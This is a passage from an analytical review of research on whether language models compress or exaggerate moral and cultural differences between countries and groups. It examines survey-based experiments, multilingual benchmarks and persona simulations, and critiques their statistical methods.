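A model that gives one answer in Spanish can't match opinion in Mexico, Spain and Uruguay unless the three publics agree. Even a model that knew the exact average for every language would therefore seem to compress the differences between countries. If a fraction w of the variance between countries lies between countries that share a language, such a model has a between-country spread ratio of

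B = √(1 − w)

With w at 20%, B is 0.89, although the model has made no mistake about any language.

Many countries also use several languages. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, 55% of the Nigerian questionnaires were in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo. A model's English answers probably reflect American and British writing much more than Nigerian writing, but a researcher who left English out would ignore more than half of the Nigerian respondents.

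Uneven fluency can also make a model's answers differ greatly between languages without any cultural cause. A model that misreads some Hindi questions will answer them differently from the English versions, for reasons unrelated to Indian morality.

### Thirteen survey questions in the surveys' own languages

Vicario and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 13 questions about whether an action is justifiable. The questions are worded identically in the World Values Survey and its sister project, the European Values Study, and the researchers used the surveys' own translations for about 90 countries and territories. The prompts named no country and kept the surveys' wording, which asks what "you" think. The experiment therefore tests whether a language alone makes the model answer like the people who speak it, not how well the model can predict their answers.

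The team ran each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted each language's average by its share of the questionnaires. Canada's score, for example, gives the English average a weight of 77% and the French average 23%.

| Topic | Questions | The model's answers | Differences between countries, compared with the surveys |
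|---|---|---|---|
| Civic cheating | Claiming benefits wrongly, avoiding fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Near "never justifiable" almost everywhere | Almost none left |
| Personal and bioethical matters | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the averages of WEIRD countries | Much smaller |
| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting than the publics of non-WEIRD countries | No clear pattern |
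| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting than the public, often near the middle of the scale | Larger |

The team formed the four topics by grouping questions on which the model's errors had a similar pattern across countries, so the method produced some of the consistency within each topic.

Nearly everywhere, the model condemned civic cheating more strongly than people did. Because its answers barely varied, this strictness couldn't exaggerate national differences.

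The paper contradicts itself about sexuality and bioethics. Its results section describes the model as stricter than the publics of non-WEIRD countries, which would exaggerate moral differences between cultures. If so, someone who asked about divorce in Arabic would get a harsher verdict than most Arabs give. But the same section places the model's answers around the range typical of WEIRD countries, whose publics are more accepting of these behaviours. Answers in that range would be more lenient than opinion in most other countries, which would compress the differences. The appendix also points to leniency, because it defines the error as the survey average minus the model's, and the errors for non-WEIRD countries are negative.

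The lenient reading is therefore much more likely, although the paper uses the opposite sign when it discusses civic cheating. On that reading, the model's Arabic answer on divorce would lie above Iraq's average of 3.8 and closer to Germany's 7.4. If the model had exaggerated Iraq's national morality, its answer would have been below 3.8.

The paper is also unclear about public order. The results section reports a consistent shift towards acceptance in non-WEIRD countries, while the discussion reports no strong distortion along cultural lines. Averaging the three questions may hide what happened on each one. A public that accepts the death penalty and rejects prostitution can have the same average as a public with the opposite views, and errors on the two questions can also cancel out.

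### Why political violence is different

Political violence is the one topic where the model widened the differences between countries. Nearly every public rejects it, so national averages in the surveys differ little, and even modest scatter in the model's answers will exceed the real spread. Suppose the national averages have a spread of 0.4 points, and the model's repeated answers in one language vary by 1.5 points. Averaging ten answers still leaves a scatter of 1.5 / √10, or 0.47 points. The model would then appear to exaggerate national differences even if the prompt language had no effect.

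Vicario and colleagues suspect that the answers depend on how the model interprets the phrase, including how severe the violence is. A translation that suggests street clashes would be judged less harshly than one that suggests assassination. The wider spread is an exaggeration in scale points, but it comes from a single question. It also doesn't mean that the more accepting answers came in the languages of the more accepting countries.

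### How random shifts can look like Westernisation

The team also measured the distance between every pair of countries as the root mean square of their differences on the 13 questions. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were generally closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while countries within the same group were slightly further apart, unless they shared a language. Vicario and colleagues interpret this as selective convergence between Western and non-Western countries.

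A simpler process could explain part of it. Imagine a model that reproduces 40% of every real difference, and in which each language also shifts the answers at random, so that any two languages end up a further 1 point apart. For two countries at a real distance d, the model's distance would be

√((0.4d)² + 1²)

Two countries that are really 3 points apart would be 1.56 points apart in the model, and two that are really 0.5 points apart would be 1.02 points apart, even with no pull towards Western values in the calculation. Pairs of a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD country tend to have large real distances, so they would shrink most. The clustering of the model's answers around WEIRD values on sexuality is better evidence of a Western pull, because random shifts would not favour those values.

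The design also causes some of the compression. Twelve of the countries and territories used only Spanish questionnaires and seven used only Arabic ones, so the model's scores are identical within each group. Shared languages also narrow the gaps between rich Western countries and others. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the country's model score can differ from Britain's by only 14% of the gap between the model's Swahili and English answers. Even if those answers were 5 points apart, the two countries' scores would differ by only 0.7 points.

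Averaging over languages also pulls multilingual countries towards the middle. The Philippine questionnaires were in seven languages. If each language shifted the answers independently and by a similar amount, the weighted average would typically shift only about 56% as much as the answers in a single language. These effects would appear in any model tested in the same way, whatever its moral training.

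To map alignment, the study's team correlated the model's 13 answers with the public's in each country, and found the best matches in English-speaking and Western European countries. As with the pooled correlations discussed earlier, a model can score well just by treating bribery as worse than divorce, so the map doesn't show that it can tell countries apart.

The team kept only one averaged score per language, so the study has no measure of spread within a country. It can't show whether the model would caricature Iraqis or Germans, and its compression result applies only to differences measured in scale points.

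### Questionnaires and dilemmas in translation

Earlier researchers mainly asked whether language makes any difference. Hämmerl's 2022 study of small models found that it did, but the differences did not reliably match those between people. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2025) found different moral-foundation profiles in eight languages. These profiles could reflect national moralities, exaggerate them, or be accidents of translation, and only a comparison with speakers of each language can show which.

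*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, by Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), made such a comparison using dilemmas about whose life to save, in 107 languages and with a benchmark of over 40 million human responses. It found that models matched people much better in some languages than in others. It also checked whether paraphrasing a question changed the answer. But, like the error measures described earlier, a score for how well a model matches people in each language can't show whether the model exaggerates, because a model that doubles the difference between two populations can get the same score as one that removes it.

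Farid and colleagues compared 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used four sets of moral problems. They translated two sets from English and one from Chinese into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has answers from speakers of all six languages, so it allows a fairer test.

Models agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly more when they read the Chinese problems in Russian than in Chinese, and about as much when they read them in English. If a language brought out the morality of its speakers, agreement should have been highest in Chinese. On UniMoral, where each language had its own human answers, agreement was highest in English and lowest in Hindi. The scores below are weighted F1, which combines how often a model's verdicts are right with how many of the right verdicts it finds, and has a maximum of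 1.

| Language | Agreement with its speakers on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The Hindi score is low enough to suggest a more basic failure than a clash between Western and Indian values. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 when the two possible answers are equally common. Poor Hindi, trouble following the instructions, or a strong bias toward one answer could each produce a score like this.

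The human benchmark also records only the majority's verdict, leaving out the size of that majority, which a test of exaggeration needs. If 52% of Arabic speakers and 48% of Russian speakers would choose the same action, the two publics barely differ, but the benchmark gives them opposite answers. A model that scored perfectly would always choose the action in Arabic and never in Russian, which greatly exaggerates the difference. The scores are therefore evidence of whether models know the majority view, but not of whether they represent the size of the differences between publics accurately.

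Farid and colleagues also studied how their best model, Qwen3.5 27B, explained its verdicts, using Llama 3.3 70B to sort the explanations into ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common framework in every language except Hindi, where the model more often reasoned from duties. They note that this fits earlier accounts of South Asian morality.

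This emphasis on duty is the closest the study comes to a national morality, but there is no matching sample of explanations from Hindi speakers, so nobody knows whether the model exaggerated it. Also, only one expert checked how the explanations were sorted, reading 20 in English and 20 in Hindi.

Another of their tests provides modest evidence against exaggeration. UniMoral includes its respondents' moral values, so the team could check whether those values predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no moral foundation was a significant predictor. If a model had stereotyped the moral outlook of Hindi speakers, the link should have been unusually strong. However, too little data could also produce a null result.

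### The morals of stories

A more direct test is to measure how much models' answers vary across languages. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had models state the moral of a story in different languages. The models came close to people's typical interpretations, but the morals they gave varied markedly less across languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

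This task avoids several problems with survey questions. Models don't have to choose a number, so they can't misread the direction of a scale, and a story gives more context than a phrase such as "political violence". The comparison also measures how much moral judgments vary, which agreement scores leave out, and its result supports the view that models compress moral differences between cultures.

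Differences between individual readers could account for some of the gap. If only a few people interpreted each story in each language, their personal tastes would make the languages look more different than they are. The result also concerns how people interpret stories, which may not match how a model judges moral issues. A model could draw the same bland moral from a story in every language and still judge divorce differently in each.

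### Bribery where the rules don't work

A language might reflect how its speakers are governed. People who deal with corrupt officials may see a small bribe as the only way to get a permit, while people who deal with honest ones may see it as cheating. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models pick up such differences from language. He used nine languages, ranging from Danish at the least corrupt end of an international index to Bengali at the most corrupt end. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated how acceptable various actions were on a scale of 1 to 5.

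The scenarios in the first study described the institutional problem openly, for example an informal payment to an official. Language explained less than 0.2% of the variation across 48,128 ratings. The prediction was that ratings would differ more between languages on institutional scenarios than on private ones, such as deceiving a friend, but the average spread between the nine languages was 0.19 points for institutional scenarios and 0.20 for private ones.

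Powdthavee suspected that words such as "bribe" trigger the same trained response in every language. The second study therefore used 15 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, one scenario stated that the institution had failed, and the other left this open. Nine private dilemmas served as controls.

Ratings differed more across languages on the ambiguous scenarios than on the private dilemmas (p = .007), while the explicit scenarios showed no significant increase over the private ones. These results don't establish that ambiguity caused the larger differences, because the preregistered test, which compared the ambiguous scenarios directly with the explicit ones, was not significant (p = .086). The private dilemmas also had lower average ratings, which left less room for languages to differ near the bottom of the scale.

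The evidence that the divergence follows real institutional differences is even weaker. For each pair of languages, Powdthavee compared the difference in moral ratings with the differences in three indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. Across all nine languages, the correlation for ambiguous scenarios was 0.16, which is not significant. It rose to 0.52 (p = .033) when he removed Chinese, but he decided to do this only after seeing the data. He treats that result as a hypothesis for a new study.

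In another preregistered test, the correlation was higher for ambiguous scenarios than for explicit ones (p = .036). However, the reported statistic matches a formula that treats the 36 language pairs as independent. Each language appears in eight pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Some results don't fit a simple explanation based on institutions. Hindi answers were consistently the most permissive, although Bengali has the lowest score on the corruption index. The two smallest spreads among the ambiguous scenarios, 0.04 and 0.05 points, were for favouring relatives over better candidates, even though this might seem a classic case of cultural difference.

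The largest spread on an ambiguous scenario was 0.34 points, about 9% of the scale's length. By the same measure, countries in the World Values Survey differ by about 7% of the scale on stealing and 23% on homosexuality. The questions are different, so this comparison is very rough, but the models' spreads don't look like exaggerated national moralities. A proper test would put the same scenarios to Danish, Hindi and Bengali speakers. Powdthavee instead compared the models with governance indices, which describe the conditions people live in and not what they think of bribery.

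The results also show how a company's choices could be mistaken for a culture's values. In the first study, switching from English to Mandarin lowered the average acceptability rating on institutional scenarios from 2.71 to 2.36 for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but only from 2.94 to 2.84 for four American models. On private dilemmas in Mandarin, DeepSeek was more lenient than the American models (2.12 against 1.79), though this reversal did not recur in the second study. Powdthavee attributes DeepSeek's strictness on institutional scenarios to content moderation of politically sensitive topics in Chinese. Someone who tested only DeepSeek might conclude that Chinese people are especially strict about corruption.

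Refusals complicate the Chinese results too. DeepSeek and GPT-4o declined to answer some of the institutional scenarios in Mandarin, so the Mandarin averages for those scenarios come from a different mix of models than the averages in other languages. This could be one reason Chinese didn't fit the pattern.

### Language against nationality

Powdthavee distinguishes what models represent about cultures from how they reason in a language. A question about the average Egyptian would draw out the former. If models represent national moralities in exaggerated form, naming a country in the prompt is a more obvious way to bring that out than changing the language.

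The few studies that tried both changing the prompt language and specifying a culture suggest that neither has a simple effect. In the study of everyday norms, asking about each country in its own language increased the spread between countries, but most of the increase had little to do with real differences. In the study of moral foundations, models still underestimated non-Western moral concern when prompted in local languages. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, prompting in Chinese and assigning a Chinese persona each moved models only slightly away from American answers.

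That last result suggests compression between the two countries, but only on average. A model could overshoot Chinese opinion on respect for authority, not shift at all on fairness, and still look slightly more Chinese overall. The same result may help explain why Danish and Chinese answers were so similar in Powdthavee's second study, even though the two languages were the furthest apart on the governance indices.

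When a prompt names a country, the differences between a model's answers can be compared with the gap between people in two countries. A fair test of prompt language should instead use the gap between people who live in the same country and answer in different languages. The surveys already include such people. In the data that Vicario and colleagues used, about 70% of Swiss questionnaires were in German and 25% in French, and about a quarter of Estonian ones were in Russian.

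Suppose French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss differ by 0.3 points on euthanasia. If a model asked about Swiss opinion in both languages gives answers 1 point apart, it has more than tripled the difference. The same model could still understate the difference between Switzerland and Egypt when the researcher changes only the country's name. Comparing language groups within a country would hold the country constant, unlike comparing Switzerland with Egypt, but it wouldn't isolate language perfectly because the groups can also differ in religion, income and history.

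## Do models preserve moral disagreement within each country?

Models mostly do not preserve moral disagreement within each country. When researchers use a model to simulate many people from one country, the simulated people usually disagree less than real ones, and much of the remaining disagreement can be random noise. This doesn't prove that models exaggerate the differences between countries, because a model can shrink those differences even more than it shrinks disagreement within them. There is good evidence that models caricature some political and educational groups, but weaker evidence that they caricature nationalities.

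### What a country's name adds to a description

Wang compared the models' national averages and individual answers with those of the same real respondents, which few studies do. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 42 questions came from the European Social Survey. Only a few are plainly moral. Three concern gay men and lesbians, and most of the others are about trust, politics, immigration or well-being. The figures below are for Qwen answering as the person described, the version Wang analysed most closely.

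When the description gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, but the full description of 20 facts gave only 0.44, so the extra detail made the ranking of countries slightly worse. Wang found that adding either political or socio-economic facts to the short description lowered the correlation.

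The full description moved the countries further apart than the name alone did, raising the between-country spread ratio, B, from 0.22 to 0.28. But the slope, which is the correlation multiplied by B, hardly changed (0.11 and 0.12). The slopes are rough because they combine medians, but they suggest that most of the extra spread had little to do with real differences between countries.

In Wang's test, on questions whose scales ran in the natural direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 when the prompt named the right country, 0.40 when it named no country and 0.34 when it named a wrong one. The drop from no name to a wrong name suggests that the model's answers depended on which country the prompt named, but the drop is small and its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

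The answers for relabelled people did not come to resemble opinions in the named country, though. Their correlation with the named country was only about 0.01 higher than with the real one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If nationality alone determined the answers, a German relabelled as Portuguese should have answered like the Portuguese. According to Wang, the name gives the model an assumption about the country that personal details do not revise. That fits the results for correctly labelled people, but the swap suggests that details such as schooling, which still pointed to Germany, partly offset a false name.

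The average of a country's regional neighbours ranked countries about as well as the country's name alone did (0.55 against 0.52, a gap smaller than the usual difference between two runs). It was also much closer to the true level than the full simulation was, with a median error of 0.056 against 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the simulation's error was a constant offset on each question, and subtracting it would cut the median error to about 0.06. But a researcher needs survey data to know the offset. Even with the offset removed, a model with a correlation of 0.44 and a B of 0.28 has a typical error only about 9% smaller than a model that gives every country the same answer.

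### Simulated individuals barely resemble the real ones

Within a country, the median correlation between simulated answers and the real answers of the same people was 0.028. The simulated answers accounted for less than 0.1% of the differences between people in the same country, while a simple regression on five personal facts accounted for about 4%. Asking Qwen to predict a person's answer, rather than to answer as that person, made no detectable difference. The correlation was low in every country, with the highest average, 0.077, in Israel.

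Part of this failure came from the unlabelled answer scales, many of which Qwen seems to have read backwards. It nearly reversed the ranking of countries on adoption by same-sex couples (−0.73), as it did on the freedom of gay people. Its answers on whether people would be ashamed of a gay or lesbian relative barely varied between countries.

The same reversal appeared among people from the same country. The five facts predicted how people felt about their household income fairly well, with a combined correlation of 0.47. The description given to the model included the person's income bracket, yet the simulated answers were negatively correlated with the real ones (−0.15). On a set of 22 questions, describing the ends of the scales in words raised the median correlation within countries from 0.01 to 0.08, still far below the 0.21 typically obtained from the five facts.

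Simulated responses can match a country's average answers well but its individuals' answers poorly. Across the 42 questions, Switzerland's simulated averages correlated with its real ones at 0.91 and Israel's at 0.75. For individuals, Israel's correlation was higher, at 0.077 compared with 0.014 for Switzerland. Across all 30 countries, the two kinds of accuracy were, if anything, negatively related (−0.21), so researchers can't infer from a country's accurate averages that its simulated individuals are accurate too.

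### Less disagreement without exaggeration

Qwen's answers within a country varied about 0.6 times as much as real answers (W, the within-country spread ratio). The differences between countries shrank much more, to 0.28 times their real size. If 10% of the variation in people's answers lies between countries, the formula for the country share gives

0.28² × 0.10 / (0.28² × 0.10 + 0.6² × 0.90) = 2.4%

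In this simulation, nationality explains only about 2% of the variation in the model's answers, compared with the assumed 10% among real people, even though the model's answers vary considerably less within countries than real people's do. Reading the scales backwards doesn't affect this result, because it leaves the spread of answers the same both within and between countries.

However, the calculation counts all of the simulated disagreement as real, even though 95% of its variance was random in Wang's repeat run. Averaging many runs for each simulated person would remove this noise and reduce W to about 0.6 × √0.05, or 0.13. The table shows how this changes the country share. The last row repeats the earlier example of an ideal guesser who knows every national average and five facts about each person.

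| | B | W | Standardised gap, relative to survey | Country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people (assumed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Wang's simulation | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2% |
| The same simulation with the noise removed | 0.28 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 33% |
| Best guesses from five facts | 1 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 72% |

The same model can therefore seem to understate the importance of nationality fourfold or overstate it threefold, depending on whether sampling noise counts as disagreement. Wang used a temperature of 0.7, and a lower temperature would probably have raised the country share without changing what the model had learned about Europeans.

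Neither 2% nor 33% is clearly the right figure. A population whose members differ at random has some of the statistical properties of a real one, which may be enough for a researcher who only needs a plausible spread of answers. But random variation shouldn't count if the question is whether the model represents Germans as people who disagree for reasons such as age, religion or politics. Removing the noise turns the answers into something like best guesses, and 33% is not excessive for best guesses, because the ideal guesser's country share is more than twice as high.

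Larger models may produce much less noise. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models the same questions twice at temperature 1.0. On American questions, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed between runs. When a model is that consistent, nearly all the disagreement among simulated people comes from differences in their descriptions. Two simulated people with the same description will almost always agree, even though real people who share a description often disagree.

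Answers that are consistent between runs can still depend on the order of the options. In a check on World Values Survey questions, reversing the order changed 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's.

### When politics or schooling decides the answer

Chen and colleagues tested directly for caricature. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and the two Claude models the profiles of real survey respondents, and had the models predict each person's answers. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries.

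They then calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explained, among both the simulated and the real people. This is the same measure as the country share, applied to any kind of group. The paper's stereotyping index is the model's figure minus the human one, so a positive index means that group membership explains too much of the variation in the simulation.

The index was positive for all four models in both surveys. Some of the American results are extreme. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% among simulated ones.

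The result for gender roles is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the models were prompted to predict a single answer, not to produce a realistic spread of answers. Political views explain 10% of the real variation. Suppose all the facts in the profile together explain 16%. An ideal predictor's answers would vary only with those facts, so political views would account for 10/16, or about 62%, of the variation in its answers, which is about the same as for the models.

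That explanation doesn't work for the question about confidence in banks, which has three possible answers: a great deal, only some, or hardly any. If politics explains 1.5% of the variation, the average answers of the political groups typically lie within about 0.12 points of the overall average on a three-point scale. An accurate guesser limited to one option per group would usually pick the same option for every group, unless the overall average fell on the border between two options. The models instead gave different answers for people with different politics, which is good evidence of caricature.

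In a similar case, Sonnet greatly exaggerated the difference between education groups on a World Values Survey question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Among real respondents, the share of answers at the high end of the scale differs by less than 5 percentage points between education groups. In Sonnet's simulation, it differed by 74 points.

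The gaps between groups were also too large overall. For Sonnet's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. Part of this could again come from asking for one answer per person. If 55% of one group and 45% of another hold an opinion, a model that always picks the more likely answer will assign that opinion to everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

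The team therefore also asked the models for the probability of each possible answer. This brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the survey's. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different), Sonnet's distance from the World Values Survey fell from 0.27 to 0.04. The probabilities seem to reflect disagreement better than the models' single answers do, although this comparison pools all the countries and could hide errors about individual ones.

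Sonnet's median stereotyping index barely changed, from 0.107 with single answers to 0.103 with probabilities. That would be strong evidence of caricature if the index uses the full probabilities, but weaker evidence if it uses only each person's most likely answer.

Wang cites a nearly opposite result from Boelaert and colleagues (2025), whose models gave almost the same distribution of answers whichever social group they were told to emulate. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both may be right about what they tested. Together they give reason to doubt any general claim that models make groups too alike or that they caricature them.

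### Countries with one or two people in them

Country is one of the groupings in the World Values Survey part of the study, along with age, sex and education. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all of "32 question–country combinations" showed significant exaggeration for three of the four models. But there were only 16 questions, so at least half of those combinations must involve another grouping.

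A more serious problem is how few people the models simulated. They answered for 1,458 pairs of respondents and questions, or about 91 people per question. Spread over 63 countries, that is fewer than two people per country.

With groups this small, country will appear to explain a great deal even if it has no effect. If n people fall into k groups at random, the groups will on average explain this share of the variation in their answers:

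(k − 1) / (n − 1)

For 91 people and 63 countries, this is 62/90, or 69%. It is this high because there are so few people per country. If each country had only one simulated person, you could predict every answer exactly from the country, and the country share would be 100% whatever the model did.

The human figures came from the full survey, which has about 1,450 people per country, so chance adds almost nothing to them. A model whose answers didn't depend on nationality could therefore get an index of about 0.6 on a question where the real country share is 10%. The confidence intervals don't solve this, because resampling the same few people reproduces the inflated share. The team's second measure, which ignores the order of the answers, doesn't solve it either, because small groups also inflate that measure. The paper reports no correction for this.

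The gaps between countries have the same weakness. With one or two simulated people per country, there will nearly always be one country where everyone gave a high answer and another where no one did.

The American results are much more reliable. About 99 people answered each question and there were seven political categories, so chance would explain roughly 6% of the variation, far less than 67%. The study therefore provides good evidence that models exaggerate the influence of politics in the United States, but doesn't establish that they exaggerate the influence of nationality. Calculating the human country share from the same 91 people would give a better comparison, as would shuffling the countries among the simulated people to see how much of the apparent effect remains.

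The choice of questions also limits the study. Only two of the 16 international questions ask whether something is justifiable, and these concern wrongly claiming benefits and avoiding a fare. The questions leave out sexual morality, where countries differ most and national reputations are strongest.

The models also predicted individuals poorly. In the World Values Survey, Sonnet's single answer matched the person's exact answer 24% of the time, while a table of the most common answers among similar people matched 39% of the time. Their average errors were similar, though, at 1.84 points for Sonnet and 1.74 for the table. The table probably got many of its exact matches by choosing popular answers such as "never justifiable".

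### Is being close to the group average a stereotype?

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested for caricature with a different measure. They took 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the World Values Survey, and gave seven models a profile of each respondent that included age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent. The geographical groups are therefore continents, not countries.

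A group's centre is the set of its members' median answers to each question. The homogenisation rate is how often the model's answers for a person are closer to that centre than the person's own answers are. The benchmark for real people is 50%, because one randomly chosen member of a group is closer to the centre than another about half the time.

In a second test, the models read a conversation about careers or investments instead of the profile. For both tests, the table shows the homogenisation rate and the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. The conversation figures are averages over the two topics.

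| Model | Homogenisation rate, profile | Homogenisation rate, conversation | Correlation with own answers, profile | Correlation with own answers, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 44% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| QwQ 32B | 67% | 52% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80% | 40% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 32% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
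| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83% | 72% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy for most models by pulling people towards their group's average. The homogenisation rate can't support such a strong conclusion. If you know only that someone is Iraqi and have to guess their view of divorce, your best guess is the Iraqi average, or the median if you want to minimise the typical size of your error. If you guess this way for everybody on every question, your homogenisation rate will be close to 100%, even though you have made the best possible use of what you know. The prompt asked for "precise, personalized responses", so guessing the average was a reasonable way to follow it.

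A rate above 50% does show that the model's answers would make a poor simulated population, because they stay closer to the centre of the group than people's own answers do and so lose some of the group's disagreement. Whether they also stereotype the group depends on whether the model put the centre in the right place and the groups the right distance apart.

The team also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For five of the seven models, the rate was significantly higher with the real groups than with shuffled ones on all six characteristics. This rules out the chance effect that could undermine the country results of Chen and colleagues. But a model that accurately represented the average of every group and exaggerated nothing would also pass the test.

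Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the lowest rate with profiles, but also the lowest correlation with people's own answers. Its answers were often further from the centre than real people's, probably because they were wrong and not because the model had captured individual differences.

### What conversations change

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenisation rate for all seven models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of characteristics prompts a stereotype, which the individual detail in a conversation weakens. But for five of the models, the correlation with people's own answers also fell. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate dropped to 32%, far below the 50% expected of real people, so its answers had moved too far from the centre.

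Another model wrote the conversations from each person's demographic profile, so they contain little information about that person's values. They reveal nothing about a particular Serbian clerk's views on divorce or religion beyond what his age, job and schooling suggest. If a model's answers for him become less typical after such a conversation, there is no reason to expect them to be closer to his own.

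Conversation length had an uneven effect. On career advice, GPT-5.1's rate was 81% with a profile, 85% after one exchange and 80% after three, before falling to 24% after five. DeepSeek V3's rate fell more steadily, from 79% to 37%, while Qwen 2.5 72B's barely fell below 73%. If conversation generally revealed the individual, the pattern would probably have been more uniform.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. When given the conversation, three of the four models tested produced answers significantly further from the group centres. This test is more relevant because real conversations can contain clues about a person's values. But it measured how far the answers were from the group, not how close they were to the person's own opinions, so it also can't show whether the models captured individual views or made errors. Qwen 2.5 7B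 gave the most encouraging result in the main experiment, because its answers became both less typical and slightly closer to people's own.

### Smaller spreads and larger gaps

Two further measurements in the same study are better evidence of caricature. When given profiles, six of the seven models produced less variation within groups than real people show. Five of the seven also put groups further apart than they really are. A best guess based on accurate group averages would reduce variation within groups, but it should not increase the distance between groups.

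Overstating the gap between groups and understating the spread within them both raise the standardised gap, which psychologists often report as an effect size. If a model makes the gap 1.2 times its real value and shrinks the spread to 0.6 of its real value, the effect size doubles, since 1.2 / 0.6 = 2. The effect size also doubles if the model gets the gap right but halves the spread. A researcher who saw only the effect size couldn't tell whether the model had exaggerated the difference between the groups or understated the disagreement within them.

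Wang's simulation shows too little variation within countries, but its gaps between countries are also far too small when measured in scale points. Its standardised gaps are about half their real size if the noise counts as disagreement, and about double if it doesn't. At least four of the seven models that Zhong and colleagues tested had both too little variation and inflated distances, because six had the first error and five had the second.

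When the models read conversations, five of the seven produced smaller distances between groups than the real ones. The same models can therefore exaggerate or compress group differences depending on how a prompt describes the person. Since the groups are based on age, class and education as well as continent, the result doesn't show how far apart a model would put Germany and Iraq.

Larger models don't seem to stereotype less. On World Values Survey questions, the larger of the two Llama models tested by Chen and colleagues had a median stereotyping index of 0.136, against 0.030 for the smaller one, based on single answers. The larger model also predicted individuals' answers more accurately (25% exactly right, against 18%), so part of the increase may come from making better use of the profile. On the American questions, based on probabilities, Sonnet's index was higher than Haiku's (0.104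 against 0.059) but its accuracy was almost the same, so better use of the profile is a less likely explanation there.

### How much should nationality count?

A realistic simulation should give nationality some influence, so it helps to know how much nationality matters compared with other characteristics. Wightman and colleagues provide a partial answer for Europe. They measured how close real respondents came to ten models' own answers, without asking the models to simulate anyone.

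Each model's answers were the same for everyone, so differences in how close people were to those answers come entirely from differences between people. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the differences in closeness. The share depends on the model because people from two countries can be equally far from one model's answers but at very different distances from another's.

These shares are also higher than one would expect for a single question, because averaging the score over many questions partly cancels out individual quirks, so they are not directly comparable with the 10% assumed above.

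Country and the 15 social characteristics together explained 28% to 43% of the differences, clearly more than either did alone. When the team reweighted each country's respondents to match the European mix of education, income, religion and the other characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. A simulation that described people's social position but left out their country would miss most of the variation between countries.

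A simulation based on country alone would also miss a lot. Protestants and Muslims, for example, differed by 0.051 in how closely they matched the models, more than half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria (0.090), the two countries furthest apart on this measure. Country also mattered much less for most models on the 21 questions about abstract personal values. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's argument that values vary much more within countries than between them, and means the right weight for nationality depends on the topic.

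The social characteristics had similar effects across Europe, since letting those effects vary by country improved the predictions only moderately. That should make the effects easier for a model to learn. Applying the same regression to simulated people would show, as a country share alone can't, whether a model gives nationality too much weight relative to religion or education.

Even together, country and all 15 characteristics left 57% to 72% of the differences between people unexplained. Much of the disagreement within a country is between people with the same demographic profile, so a model needs other information to reproduce it person by person. Wang cites Park and colleagues (2024), who built simulated people from real people's interviews or survey answers about themselves. The simulated people matched the real people's answers 82% to 86% as well as the real people matched their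 own answers two weeks later. This method requires interviewing or surveying people first, which is the expense that silicon sampling is supposed to avoid.

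## Why are cultural differences distorted, and what reduces the distortion?

Researchers have proposed several causes for these errors, and each would distort the answers differently. If models learn from writing about what makes a country unusual, they should overstate the differences between countries. If they have seen little text from a country and fall back on Western answers, they should understate them. Training a model to give answers people like could remove disagreement within every country from its answers, and misreading the answer scale could create meaningless differences. The best way to test a cause is to change it and see whether the error changes, but researchers have done this for only some of the proposed causes.

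### Writing about what sets a country apart

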